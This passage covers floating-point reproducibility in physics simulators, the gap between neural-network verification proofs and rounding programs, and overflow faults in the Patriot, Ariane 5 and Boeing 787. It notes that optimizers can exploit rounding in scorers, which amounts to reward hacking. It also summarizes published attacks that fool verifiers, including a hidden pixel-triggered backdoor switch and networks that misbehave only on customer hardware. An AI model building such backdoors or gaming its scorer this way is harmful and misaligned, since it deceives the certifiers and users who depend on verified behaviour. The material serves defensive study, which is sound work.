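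Once the tester knows which operation gave different results, the cause is often easy to identify. If it is a library function and its inputs match, the libraries differ. If it is a multiplication followed by an addition, the compiler may have fused them on one machine. If it is a sum of the same terms, they were probably added in a different order. A mismatch that appears once in thousands of runs and never again may be a memory error, which is why Chance and colleagues tested their computer's memory first.

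Developers use simpler versions of this test to catch new faults. For every proposed change, Box2D's automatic tests run a scene of falling, hinged bodies on several platforms. They check how many steps pass before everything comes to rest (310 in one version) and a hash of the final positions and rotations. Avian, a physics engine for the Bevy game framework, has copied the test. A final hash can detect a difference, but developers need a hash for each step to find the cause.

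### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it prevents | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed binary | Different compilers, settings and versions | Thread order; libraries that adapt to the processor |
| Strict compiler settings | Reordering and unwanted fusion | Library functions and thread order |
| Correctly rounded functions | Different results from sine, logarithm and so on | The order of additions; fused operations |
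| Fixed-point physics | Rounding differences in sums and products | The order in which the solver handles contacts |

Distributing one fixed binary is the easiest remedy, but it should include the mathematical library. Some libraries choose a version of each function based on which instructions the processor supports, so the same file can give different results on two processors. WebAssembly avoids this for code inside the module, but not for functions the module calls from the browser.

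Strict settings help when the program must run on several kinds of processor. With GCC and Clang, -ffp-contract=off prevents fusion, and leaving out the fast-math options prevents most reordering. The settings must also apply to every library the simulator compiles or loads.

A correctly rounded function has only one permitted result for each input in a given rounding mode, so all correct implementations agree. Replay doesn't need correct rounding if every machine uses the same implementation. Box2D's developer wrote his own approximations of sine, cosine and arctangent, which are less accurate than the standard versions but give identical results everywhere.

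Fixed-point arithmetic behaves the same on all common processors, and threads can add forces in any order and get the same total, provided that nothing saturates. But Box2D's developer rejected fixed point because he expected it to be slower, harder to program and prone to overflow, and to reduce the size of the usable world. In the 32-bit format with a scale of 1/65,536, squaring any distance above about 181 metres overflows.

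Ordinary rigid-body physics no longer needs fixed-point arithmetic to match across machines, as Box2D, Rapier and Jolt show. Fixed point was once the usual advice for games with this requirement. If a simulator already uses floating point, it is usually better to keep it and use a fixed binary, strict settings, shared function implementations and a fixed contact order. Fixed point still makes sense on processors without reliable floating-point hardware.

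### What a matching replay proves

If every hash matches, the second machine has reproduced the recorded trajectory, so any property the tester checked on the recording also holds for the replay. A full match also makes it unlikely that a memory error or an altered log produced the original score.

A matching replay does not prove that the trajectory is physically right. Chance and colleagues call rounding error "incorrectness that is in fact repeatable" and distinguish precision (getting the same result each time) from accuracy (being close to the true result). For example, the single-precision body 100 km from the origin should move at 1 m/s, but every machine that follows IEEE 754 and performs the same operations will compute 1.875 m/s, and all the hashes will match.

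Reproducibility can help an optimizer, because an exploit that works on one machine then works on all of them. A tester should therefore compare different builds before making them identical. Even without an exploit, chaos can give a candidate a lead that appears on only one build, so the tester should compare the candidate's average losses with those of ordinary solutions, as with random rounding.

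Matching hashes are evidence only for the machines and inputs tested. A proof with enough margin can cover any machine whose rounding errors stay within a known bound.

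## Carrying a proof about real numbers over to the program that runs

A neural network verifier tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a given set, for example that the network puts every slightly altered copy of an image in the same class. Most of these proofs assume exact real arithmetic. A processor rounds the results, so the running network computes a slightly different function, which the proof doesn't cover.

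Often the difference is harmless. If the verifier proves that the correct class always leads by a margin of at least 2 points, and rounding changes each score by less than 0.001, the program and the model choose the same class. The proof may fail to carry over when the margin is smaller than the rounding error.

### Why optimization produces thin margins

Suppose a planner looks for the shortest path that keeps a robot at least 30 cm from a pillar. If a path passes the pillar at 31 cm, moving it closer makes it shorter, so the best path passes at exactly 30 cm. That path is legal in exact arithmetic, but rounding can put the computed distance just above or just below the limit. Circle packings have the same problem, because the circles in the best ones touch.

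Random paths rarely have this problem. If their closest distances were spread evenly between 30 and 130 cm, only one in a million would come within a micrometre of the limit. Losing a micrometre of clearance does no physical harm, but it matters if the program then takes a different branch, reports a different class or accepts an invalid record.

Rounding can also make values land exactly on boundaries that exact arithmetic would almost never hit. In *Numerical influence of ReLU’(0) on backpropagation*, Bertoin, Bolte and colleagues studied the value assigned to the slope of the ReLU function at 0, where the graph has a corner and the slope is undefined. Libraries use 0, but 1 would be equally defensible. In exact arithmetic, the choice makes no difference to training, with probability 1, because a unit's input is almost never exactly 0. Bertoin and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of weights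 for a small network and ran the MNIST digits through each. The choice changed at least one gradient for every weight set in 16-bit arithmetic, for 40 per cent of them in single precision, and for none in double precision.

These percentages are high partly because each weight set had so many chances to produce a zero. With 60,000 images and 768 hidden units, a single pass computes about 46 million values. If the values were independent, one relevant zero in every 90 million would give 40 per cent. An optimizer doesn't need so many attempts, because it can move towards the boundary rather than reach it by chance.

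### Searching for images with thin margins

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, did this with MIPVerify, a complete verifier, which is supposed to prove or disprove every claim given enough time. MIPVerify expresses the question as an optimization problem with linear constraints and some whole-number variables, which the commercial solver Gurobi solves in double precision. The claim was that a network gives the same class to every image whose pixels all lie within ε of the original's.

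They first proved that images with arbitrarily small margins exist. For an image x, let f(x) be the smallest margin of class t over all the permitted alterations of x. Then f(x) is positive if the network robustly puts x in class t, and negative if it puts x in another class. The network's scores change continuously with the pixels, so f does too, and along the line between an image of each kind it takes every value in between. So for any positive number E, there is an image whose smallest margin is between 0 and E. A verifier that is correct for real arithmetic has to declare this image robust, even if E is far below the program's rounding error.

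The search for such images has three steps:

1. Darken a natural image by multiplying its pixels by a factor between 0 and 1. Adjust the factor until the verifier declares the image robust but rejects a version whose factor is less than 10^-7 smaller.
2. Find the altered copy with the smallest margin. Ask the verifier whether the margin always exceeds some threshold, and adjust the threshold until a provable value and an unprovable one are less than 10^-7 apart. For the unprovable value, the verifier returns an altered image that is almost the worst possible.
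3. Add random noise of at most 2 × 10^-7 to patches of that image, staying within ε of the darkened original. Keep each change that lowers the margin on the real program, and stop after 1,000 rounds.

The third step works because small changes to the input alter the rounding irregularly. When Jia and Rinard changed one pixel by up to a millionth, the scores fluctuated even though no ReLU unit switched on or off.

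They tested the method on two small networks, one for MNIST with ε = 0.1 and one for the CIFAR-10 photographs with ε = 2/255. For each network, they took 32 images that the verifier had certified as robust and attacked five implementations of the convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across the image. Winograd convolution is a faster method with larger rounding errors.

| Implementation | MNIST successes (of 32) | CIFAR-10 successes (of 32) |
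|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, PyTorch's default | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The search found a misclassified image in 82 of the 320 cases. Winograd accounts for 32 of these, about twice the MNIST total and about twice the 15 successes against PyTorch's default.

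The 238 failures are weak evidence of safety. Many began the third step with a large margin, up to 3.7, because the verifier had run out of time or its result had differed from the program's. The search succeeded in all 35 cases where the margin on the real program started below 8.3 × 10^-7, and in 18 of them the image was already misclassified before any noise was added. The largest margin the search overcame was 3.2 × 10^-4. The experiment doesn't separate the network's rounding from errors in the verifier, which also uses floating point, so some of the false claims may have been wrong in exact arithmetic too.

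### Slack in an incomplete verifier

An incomplete verifier is faster but sometimes gives no answer. CROWN, for example, replaces each ReLU with straight lines above and below it and computes a lower bound on the margin. The true margin is usually higher, and the difference is the verifier's slack. Jia and Rinard ran CROWN on the 32 original MNIST images and their darkened, thin-margin versions. It proved 29 of the originals robust but none of the darkened images, although MIPVerify had declared all of them robust.

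Slack gives some accidental protection against rounding error. CROWN can prove an image robust only if the true margin exceeds the slack, so it can't certify images whose margins are about as small as the rounding error. But nobody chose the slack to cover rounding, and its size varies. A ReLU unit adds no slack if CROWN's bounds show that it is always on or always off, because CROWN then doesn't need the approximate lines.

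Jia and Rinard used this to build a network for which CROWN's proof fails when the program runs. All its ReLU units are always on, except a last unit u, whose bias is as large as possible while keeping u off in exact arithmetic. The network's two scores are u and the constant 10^-7. In exact arithmetic u is always 0, so CROWN proves that the second class always wins. In the running program, rounding can raise u above 10^-7. The search found inputs that changed the class on all five implementations.

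Such a network would look odd because its scores are so close to 0. An attacker can disguise it by multiplying the scores by 10^7, spreading that factor over several layers, and clipping the results to between −2 and 2. The rounding error then changes the scores by whole points, so a large computed margin doesn't prove the network is safe either.

### Attacks on certified distances

Some methods return a certified radius, a distance within which no change to the input can alter its class. For a linear classifier, which uses the sign of w·x + b to assign the class, the exact radius is |w·x + b|/‖w‖, the distance from the input x to the plane that separates the classes. If rounding makes the computed radius slightly too large, a point inside it can lie on the other side of the plane.

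Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for such points by moving straight towards the plane by the computed radius and then trying neighbouring floating-point values. They measured each alteration's length leniently, with ordinary floating point, which can understate it, and strictly, with the upper limit from interval arithmetic. On random linear classifiers with up to 100 inputs, the success rate levelled off at around 50 per cent by the lenient measure and 5 per cent by the strict one. On linear classifiers that tell two MNIST digits apart, the highest rates were 23 per cent and 0.16 per cent respectively.

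The strict results are more convincing, since an alteration that succeeds under the lenient measure may actually be too long. For neural networks, Jin and colleagues used only the lenient measure. A successor of CROWN wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 altered images, or 2.6 per cent. A verifier based on Gurobi wrongly certified 16 per cent for an ordinary network and 61 per cent for one trained to have only positive weights and biases in its hidden layer. Gurobi's own tolerances may partly explain these rates. Unlike Jia and Rinard's method, this attack works on natural test images without darkening them first.

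### A network with a hidden switch

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, caused much larger errors by designing the network themselves. Its central unit adds a huge number ω, then −ω, then 1, which gives 1. If a program adds ω and 1 first, absorption removes the 1, and the result is 0. The deployed network adds the 1 last because it is the unit's bias. The verifier's solver uses another order, so the verifier computes that the unit's output is always 0.

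Zombori and colleagues tried values of ω from 2^54 to 2^70, each with 500 settings of another parameter, and ran MIPVerify with three solvers. It gave the wrong answer every time. A weight of 2^54 is easy to notice, so they also spread it over 20 layers, where the individual weights average only about 6.5, or 50 layers, where they average about 2.1. On these versions, MIPVerify was wrong with all three solvers for every ω above 2^54, and in at least 92 per cent of cases at 2^54.

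They then used the unit as a switch in a normal MNIST classifier. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network adds one to the digit it would otherwise report, and 9 becomes 0. That pixel is black in every MNIST image, so ordinary tests never trigger the switch. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.1 can cause a wrong answer on every image. MIPVerify reported that this was possible for 4.38 per cent of images, the same share as for the classifier without the switch.

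Zombori and colleagues propose changing every weight at random by up to one part in a billion before verification. This barely affects normal networks, and the changed classifier kept its accuracy of 98.11 per cent. However, ω and −ω no longer cancel, and the remainder is far larger than 1. About half the time, this turns the switch off permanently. Otherwise the switch still works, but the verifier can now detect it, and MIPVerify found an error for 98.3 per cent of the test images. An authority could handle both outcomes by approving only the changed network. The defence has not been proved to work, and Zombori and colleagues expect other attacks to defeat it.

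### Networks that respond to the machine

An attacker can also use the machine as the trigger. In double precision, adding 2^53, 1 and 1 from left to right gives 2^53, but adding the two 1s first gives 2^53 + 2. A unit that then subtracts 2^53 returns 0 on a machine that uses the first order and 2 on one that uses the second. The attacker can connect this unit to the rest of the network so that it behaves well where the authority tests it and misbehaves where customers run it. Other units could detect the number format in the same way.

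Interval arithmetic doesn't prevent this if the verifier assumes one order of addition. Slides from the car-parts maker Continental (2026) use the same sum. If the verifier adds the two 1s first, both interval limits are 2^53 + 2, which excludes the 2^53 that another machine computes. If it adds from left to right, the interval runs from 2^53 to 2^53 + 4 and covers both results. Continental announced two verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, that are supposed to allow for every order of addition. In February 2026 the work was still unpublished, so outsiders could not check the claim.

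The attacks need very different amounts of access:

| Attack | What the attacker controls | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|
| Darkened images (Jia and Rinard) | The whole input image | The network, the verifier and the program that runs it |
| Natural images (Jin and colleagues) | A small alteration to an existing image | The network and its certified radius |
| Network that deceives CROWN (Jia and Rinard) | The network and the input | How the verifier merges layers |
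| Hidden switch (Zombori and colleagues) | The network, the order of addition and one pixel | That the solver adds in another order |
| Machine as trigger | The network | How the testing and customer machines differ |

A company that trains its own networks mainly has to worry about the first two, but anyone who certifies networks from outside suppliers has to consider all five.

### What the verifiers' competition checks

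The field's annual competition shows how current verifiers treat rounding. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong result. There is usually no answer key, so a false proof goes unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. If two tools disagree, the organizers run the counterexample through onnxruntime, a standard program, and count the proof as wrong only if the counterexample works there.

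In 2025 the organizers discovered, for the first time, that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another because of rounding. They therefore scored the competition twice, once strictly and once accepting counterexamples that missed by up to 10^-6. These are the numbers of incorrect results in the main track:

| Tool | Strict | With tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
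| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN and nnenum | 0 | 0 |

The tolerance allowed more counterexamples to count, so 433 claimed proofs went from being scored right to being scored wrong, 382 of them from SobolBox. These proofs may still be right about the real-valued model, since a counterexample accepted only because of the tolerance may not be one in exact arithmetic. But a change of 10^-6 was enough to change their scores, and a proof with so little margin is of little use for another machine.

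The rules don't require a tool to account for the network's rounding. The report's description of PyRAT claims floating-point soundness, while its description of the winner, α,β-CROWN, mentions only that it computes in 32 or 64 bits. Kaulen and colleagues suggest looking for counterexamples that work on all hardware and, in the long term, requiring tools to supply checkable proofs. A checkable proof would expose a verifier's rounding errors, but it would still have to describe the arithmetic of the deployed network.

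### Decoding aircraft positions

Control software has the same gap between proof and program, and two projects have closed it for particular systems. The first project dealt with the radio messages in which aircraft report their positions. To save space, the Compact Position Reporting algorithm divides the globe into zones about 6 degrees of latitude high and sends only the position within the zone, as a 17-bit number. One step is 6/131,072 of a degree, or about 5 metres. The receiver works out the zone from a known position nearby, or from two messages that use slightly different zone heights. If it picks the wrong zone, the aircraft appears about 670 km from its true position.

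The program finds the zone number by dividing and dropping the fraction, so near a zone boundary even a tiny rounding error can change it. In a constructed example, zones are 0.1 wide and the position is 1.0. In double precision, 1.0/0.1 rounds to exactly 10, which puts the position at the start of zone 10. But the stored value of 0.1 is slightly too large, so ten zones extend slightly past 1.0, and an exact remainder function returns 0.09999999999999995, almost a whole zone. A program that combines the two results puts the position at about 1.1.

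Some aircraft will always be close to a boundary, so a margin can't solve this. NASA researchers instead changed the algorithm. Using the proof assistant PVS, they found that the conditions in the published standard did not guarantee correct decoding even in exact arithmetic, and proved that slightly stricter conditions do. They then rewrote the formulas to reduce rounding error, proved the new version equivalent to the original in real arithmetic, and verified a double-precision C program with Frama-C, the tool from the vibrating-string proof. A proof about rounding alone would not have revealed the fault in the standard.

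### From a proof about motion to machine code

VeriPhy, a toolchain from 2018, starts from a model that combines a controller's decisions with differential equations for the motion. The prover KeYmaera X shows that the model is safe in real arithmetic. VeriPhy then derives monitors, short tests of whether a proposed command and the motion that follows fit the model. It replaces the real numbers in these tests with intervals of machine integers, and a verified compiler, CakeML, translates the tests into machine code. Proofs connect each stage to the next.

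Suppose a robot moves at 1 m/s and can accelerate or brake at 1 m/s², and its controller makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. If it accelerates until the next decision and then brakes, it needs

v²/2b + (a/b + 1)(aT²/2 + vT) = 0.5 + 2 × 0.105 = 0.71 metres.

Here v is the speed, a the acceleration, b the braking rate and T the time between decisions. If the intervals put the needed distance between 0.709 and 0.711 metres and the distance to the obstacle is 0.71, accelerating may or may not be safe. The monitor treats the command as unsafe and the robot brakes, so rounding can make the robot stop early but not late.

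The monitors check only the controller's output, so the controller can be an unverified neural network. The guarantee still depends on the sensors and on the motion matching the model. A monitor can detect a mismatch, but by then the robot may already be outside the conditions the proof covers.

### Comparing the repairs

| Repair | What it guarantees | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Margin above a proven error bound | The result holds on every implementation within the bound | Inputs with thin margins stay unproved |
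| Directed rounding | The verifier's own rounding can't cause a false proof | Covers the network's rounding only if the intervals include it |
| Exact solver | The result is true of the real-valued model | Probably very slow; doesn't cover a network that rounds |
| Quantized network | The model and the program compute the same numbers | Needs retraining and a new proof |
| Reasoning about floating-point semantics | The result is true of one exact sequence of operations | Practical only for small programs |

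The simplest repair is to add an arbitrary margin, but the table omits it because it guarantees nothing. For example, one could prove a network robust for ε = 0.1 and claim robustness only for ε = 0.09999. Jia and Rinard object that no floating-point complete verifier at the time came with a bound on its own error, so nobody knew whether a margin of 0.00001 was enough. The error may be far larger for some networks. MIPVerify has returned NaN for networks from which researchers had removed some connections, and an attacker can scale the scores at will. Even a large margin fails against the hidden switch, because the verifier doesn't detect the switch at any ε.

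Jin and colleagues make the same objection to subtracting a constant from the certified radius, and report rounding errors from 10^-13 to 1,000. The error of 1,000 comes from a constructed classifier whose radius is more than 10^16, so the relative error is below one part in 10^13. Subtracting a small percentage of the radius would have covered that error, but it isn't safe in general, because w·x and b can nearly cancel close to the plane, and the relative error then has no fixed limit.

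Directed rounding gives a bound that adapts to each input. Jin and colleagues used interval arithmetic to compute the radius of random linear classifiers and took the lower limit, which reduced the attack's success rate to zero by both measures. For neural networks, some incomplete verifiers already track rounding in this way. Jia and Rinard warn that such a proof depends on how the network computes its sums, and that switching to Winograd convolution or bfloat16 can invalidate it. They recommend documenting which implementations each sound verifier covers.

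The verifier computes ranges for each unit before it calls the solver, so both the ranges and the solver have to be exact. Even then, the proof is about a network that runs without rounding, and Jia and Rinard knew of no deep-learning library that could run a network that way.

Quantization solves the problem by changing the network to match the proof. Suppose all activations are multiples of s₀ and all weights are multiples of s₁. Every exact sum of products is then a multiple of s₀s₁. If the program's error is at most E and s₀s₁ is greater than 2E, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of s₀s₁ gives the exact answer. Because E can be a very loose bound, this is much easier than bounding the error tightly.

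A suitable choice of activations and weights prevents rounding error in a network's sums. Suppose they are multiples of 1/256 between −1 and 1, and each unit adds 256 products. Every partial sum is then a multiple of 2^-16 and at most 2^8 in magnitude, so it fits in the 24 significant bits of single precision. Ordinary addition is therefore exact in any order, which also disables the machine-dependent trigger. The network must still round each result to a multiple of 1/256 for the next layer, and the proof must include that step. A proof about the original network doesn't carry over to its quantized version, because quantization changes the scores far more than ordinary rounding does.

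A proof that reasons directly about floating-point semantics needs no margin. General solvers can represent each rounding exactly, but verifiers don't use them this way because it is too slow. For a short function like a zone calculation or a braking test, the running time may be acceptable.

### The condition for a transfer

All these repairs aim to satisfy the same inequality. Let q be a quantity that must stay above zero, such as a robot's clearance. Suppose the proof shows that q is at least m in the real-valued model for every permitted input. The deployed system differs from the model by at most D because the model is imperfect, and by at most a further R because of rounding. Its value of q is then at least m − D − R, so the property carries over if

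m > D + R.

For a classifier, q is the margin between the correct class's score and the highest other score. If rounding changes each score by at most E, then R = 2E, because the two scores can move in opposite directions. If the verifier's own calculation of the margin can be wrong by up to V, D should include V.

R has to hold for every implementation that users may run. For example, a single layer might add 784 products in single precision, with pixels between 0 and 1 and weights that average 0.05 in magnitude. The magnitudes of the products then add up to at most 39.2. Each product goes through at most about 784 roundings in any order of addition, so to first order the error is at most 784 × 2^-24 × 39.2, or about 0.0018. A proven margin above 0.0037 therefore carries over to any machine that computes the layer as a plain sum in single precision. It doesn't carry over to bfloat16, whose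 rounding errors are 65,536 times larger, or to Winograd convolution, which performs different operations. In a deep network, later layers can amplify the errors of earlier ones, and the bound may exceed any realistic margin.

The errors also have to cover the whole run. If each step adds an error of at most d + r, from the model and from rounding, and multiplies the existing error by at most L, the total after N steps is at most

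(d + r)(1 + L + L² + ... + L^(N−1)).

Suppose a robot has a proven clearance of 5 cm. Its model is wrong by up to 10 micrometres per step, and rounding adds up to 0.1 micrometres. For 10 seconds at 240 steps a second, the result depends mostly on L:

| L | Bound on total error | Part due to rounding | Does the proof carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.0 mm | 0.01 mm | Yes |
| 1 | 24 mm | 0.24 mm | Yes |
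| 1.001 | 101 mm | 1.0 mm | No |

Rounding contributes only 1 per cent in all three cases, so more precise arithmetic wouldn't fix the third case, but a controller that keeps L below 1 by correcting deviations would. The inequality also applies to Kellison and Appel's spring simulation. If the true motion never exceeds 1, their error bound of 0.0308 guarantees that the simulated position stays below 1.04, but not that it stays below 1.02.

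The formula applies only if the program takes the same branches as the model and no value overflows or becomes NaN. Where rounding can change a branch, the proof needs a margin at that test as well, or a bound on the jump. Overflow and NaN must be ruled out because no finite r covers them. The bounds on d, r and L usually hold only in a limited region, so someone must prove that the deployed system stays inside it, as Kellison and Appel did by induction.

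## Auditing deployed systems for overflow and accumulated error

A bound on rounding error holds for a stated range of inputs and a stated running time. Deployed systems can exceed both, because operators leave them on longer than the designers expected and engineers reuse old code in faster machines. Official reports describe such faults in a missile battery, a rocket and an airliner.

### Patriot, 1991

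On 25 February 1991, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which hit an army barracks and killed 28 Americans. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office, traces the failure to how the battery's computer converted time.

After the radar detects a Scud, the computer predicts where the missile will be next and processes only the part of the beam around that point, called the range gate. The prediction uses the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. The clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, which was exact. To get seconds, the program multiplied the count by 0.1, which has an infinite expansion in binary. The program kept 23 digits after the binary point and dropped the rest, so instead of 0.1 it used

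838,860 / 8,388,608 = 0.0999999046...

The relative error is 2^-20, or about one part in a million. After 100 hours (360,000 seconds), the converted time was therefore 360,000 × 2^-20 = 0.3433 seconds too small, the same error that GAO lists.

GAO says that the registers had 24 bits but does not give the stored constant. Skeel worked out the constant from the published clock errors and says in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (July 1992) that further inquiries essentially confirmed it. If the constant had had 24 binary digits after the point, the error would have been only 0.129 seconds.

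GAO's appendix lists a range-gate shift of 687 metres after 100 hours. It evidently uses a missile speed of about 2,000 m/s, since dividing the shift by the clock error of 0.3433 seconds gives that speed, and the other rows imply the same one. But GAO's main text puts a Scud's speed at 3,750 miles per hour (1,676 m/s), which gives a shift of 575 metres. *The Patriot Missile Failure* uses the lower speed and puts the distance at more than half a kilometre. The difference doesn't affect the conclusion, because the system lost its target after about 20 hours, and at either speed the shift after 100 hours was five times the shift after 20 hours.

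However, the clock error alone doesn't explain the failure. As Skeel points out, tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses. If both times are too small by one part in a million, so is the difference between them. For pulses one second apart, that is an error of a microsecond, in which a Scud travels less than 2 millimetres.

According to Skeel, programmers had partly fixed the conversion. To cope with fast missiles, they added a subroutine that converted the clock time more accurately. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, but the programmers missed some. The program then subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, which left the whole 0.3433 seconds in the result. GAO doesn't mention the partial fix, and Skeel doesn't name his informants. But something like it must have happened, or the shift would not have grown with the running time.

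The Army had enough data to predict the failure. On 11 February, it received Israeli measurements showing that the range gate shifted by 20 per cent in 8 hours. Because the shift was proportional to running time, it would reach 50 per cent after 20 hours, and the system could then no longer track a Scud. According to GAO, Army officials did not use the data to work out this limit. On 21 February, they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

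An accurate clock might not have saved the barracks, since Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

### Ariane 5, 1996

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, 39 seconds after main engine ignition began. In *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, the inquiry board chaired by Lions (1996) traced the failure to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and motion. The rocket carried two of these systems, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software.

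Before lift-off, the software aligned each unit's sensors with gravity and north. To check the alignment, it calculated a value called BH, which depended on the measured horizontal velocity. It stored BH as a 64-bit floating-point number and converted it to a signed 16-bit integer, whose largest value is 32,767. During the flight, BH exceeded that limit and the conversion raised an error. The specification required the processor to shut down after any such error.

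The standby unit shut down first, and the active unit followed within a tenth of a second, because both ran the same program and measured the same motion. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket broke apart.

The engineers had looked for this kind of fault and found seven variables that could cause a conversion error. They protected only four, to keep the processor's workload below 80 per cent. They judged that the other three, including BH, were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this against trajectory data. The assumption held for Ariane 4, which used nearly the same software, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

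The calculation had no use after lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets, it ran for 50 seconds after the units entered flight mode so that the countdown could restart quickly after a late hold. This happened once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature but kept it. The 50-second period began 3 seconds before ignition, so the calculation would have ended about 10 seconds after the error.

The evidence for this account of the Ariane 5 failure is strong. The board read the details of the error from the recovered units' memory and reproduced the failure in simulations using the actual trajectory. It concluded that a ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the fault. Nobody ran that test because the unit's specification didn't include Ariane 5's trajectory, and the full-system simulations used software models instead of the real units.

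If the conversion had saturated at 32,767, the rocket would probably have kept flying, because BH no longer served a purpose by then. But in a scorer, silent saturation can turn a violation into a pass, so the right response to an overflow depends on how the result is used.

### Boeing 787, 2015

In a directive in the Federal Register (2015), the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that a Boeing 787 could lose all alternating-current power after 248 days of continuous operation. At that point, a software counter in each generator control unit overflows and the unit enters a failsafe mode. If the four main units started at the same time, they all enter failsafe mode together, even in flight. Boeing had reported the problem after laboratory testing.

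The figure fits a signed 32-bit counter that counts hundredths of a second:

2^31 / 100 = 21,474,836 seconds = 248.55 days.

But the directive gives neither the counter's size nor its rate, so this mechanism is an inference. An unsigned 32-bit counter that counts 200 times a second would overflow at the same moment.

The FAA ordered airlines to switch off each aircraft's power at least every 120 days, or within seven days if it had already been on for longer. Two intervals add up to 240 days, so an airline that missed one shutdown would still have had about a week before reaching 248 days. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced this order with one to install corrected software within 12 months. It repeats the 248-day figure but adds no detail about the counter.

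### Whether an optimizer would find such faults

No optimizer searched for these faults. The Patriot fault arose because the battery ran for too long in a war, the Ariane 5 fault because the designers chose a new trajectory, and the 787 fault needed only that the aircraft stay switched on. These cases show that arithmetic errors can reach certified and qualified systems, but they don't show how often a learning agent would find such errors.

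An agent could reach some of these faults more easily than others. A counter that depends only on time overflows at the same moment whatever the agent does, and a training episode of a few minutes ends before then. BH depended on how the rocket moved, so a search over trajectories could have triggered the error in less than a minute of simulated flight. An audit before training should therefore start with the values that an agent's behaviour can change.

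The three cases are also old. *Potentially deadly automotive software defects* is a partial list, drawn mostly from US recall notices, that runs to November 2025. None of its entries for 2024 and 2025 gives overflow or rounding as the cause. This is only weak evidence that such faults have become rare, because a recall notice may not explain the cause. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E073* (2025), for example, the manufacturer of a brake controller left the cause field blank.

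### Computing the time to overflow

An audit can begin with a list of every counter in the system, including its size, its rate, what resets it and what happens when it overflows. The examples from here on are constructed. For a counter that starts at zero, the time to overflow is the number of values it can count through, divided by the number of counts per second:

| Counter | 100 counts per second | 1,000 per second | 1,000,000 per second |
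|---|---|---|---|
| Signed 16-bit integer | 5.5 minutes | 33 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| Single precision (stops at 2^24) | 47 hours | 4.7 hours | 17 seconds |
| Signed 32-bit integer | 249 days | 25 days | 36 minutes |
| Unsigned 32-bit integer | 497 days | 50 days | 72 minutes |
| Signed 64-bit integer | 2.9 billion years | 292 million years | 292,000 years |

An audit should calculate the time to overflow from the fastest rate at which the system can change the counter. For example, a robot's wheel sensor might add 4,096 counts per turn when the wheel rolls forward and subtract them when it rolls back. The count may stay small for years in ordinary use, but if a policy drives the robot forward continuously at 10 wheel turns a second, a signed 32-bit counter overflows in 14.6 hours.

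Changing to a 64-bit counter is usually the simplest repair. If that isn't possible, the program has to handle the wrap. Suppose an unsigned 32-bit clock counts milliseconds and reads 4,294,967,000 when a program sets a deadline one second ahead. The deadline wraps to 704, so the test "now >= deadline" is true immediately. If the program instead computes "now − start" in unsigned arithmetic and compares the result with 1,000, the subtraction wraps too and the test works.

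### Checking clocks at the longest run time

A clock can become inaccurate long before it overflows. If each tick has a constant relative error, the clock error is that relative error multiplied by the running time. Multiplying again by the speed of a tracked object gives the error in its position when, as in the Patriot, the clock error doesn't cancel. The auditor can also reverse the calculation to get the longest safe run:

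longest run = permitted position error / (relative clock error × speed).

For a permitted error of 100 metres, a relative error of 2^-20 and a speed of 1,676 m/s, the answer is about 17 hours.

Clocks that store seconds as floating-point numbers also lose resolution as they run. In single precision, the spacing between representable times grows as follows:

| Time on the clock | Spacing |
|---|---|
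| 1 hour | 0.24 ms |
| 1 day | 7.8 ms |
| 100 hours | 31 ms |
| 30 days | 0.25 s |
| 248 days | 2 s |

If a simulator adds 1/240 of a second to such a clock at every step, the clock develops the same kind of error as the position of a body far from the origin. At 65,536 seconds, or about 18 hours, it starts running at 1.875 times the correct speed. At 131,072 seconds it stops, and a controller that waits for a certain time could then wait forever.

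To avoid both problems, a program can count steps in a 64-bit integer and divide by 240 in double precision when it needs the time in seconds. All parts of the program should use the same conversion function. If someone improves it, the auditor should search for every other place that converts the same clock, since mixing old and new conversions can be worse than using only the old one.

### Rechecking reused code

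The auditor also needs a list of every conversion to a smaller format. For each conversion, the list should give the largest value that can reach it, the largest value the smaller format can hold, and the evidence for the first of these. Static tools based on abstract interpretation can supply some of the ranges of incoming values. A claim that a value is "physically limited" is enough evidence only if someone states the limit and the machine it applies to.

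When a new system reuses the code, the auditor recalculates the ranges. The Lions report does not give BH's values on Ariane 4. But if BH grows in proportion to horizontal velocity, a fivefold increase is safe only if the old maximum was below 32,767 / 5, or about 6,553. An engineer could have checked this without simulating a flight.

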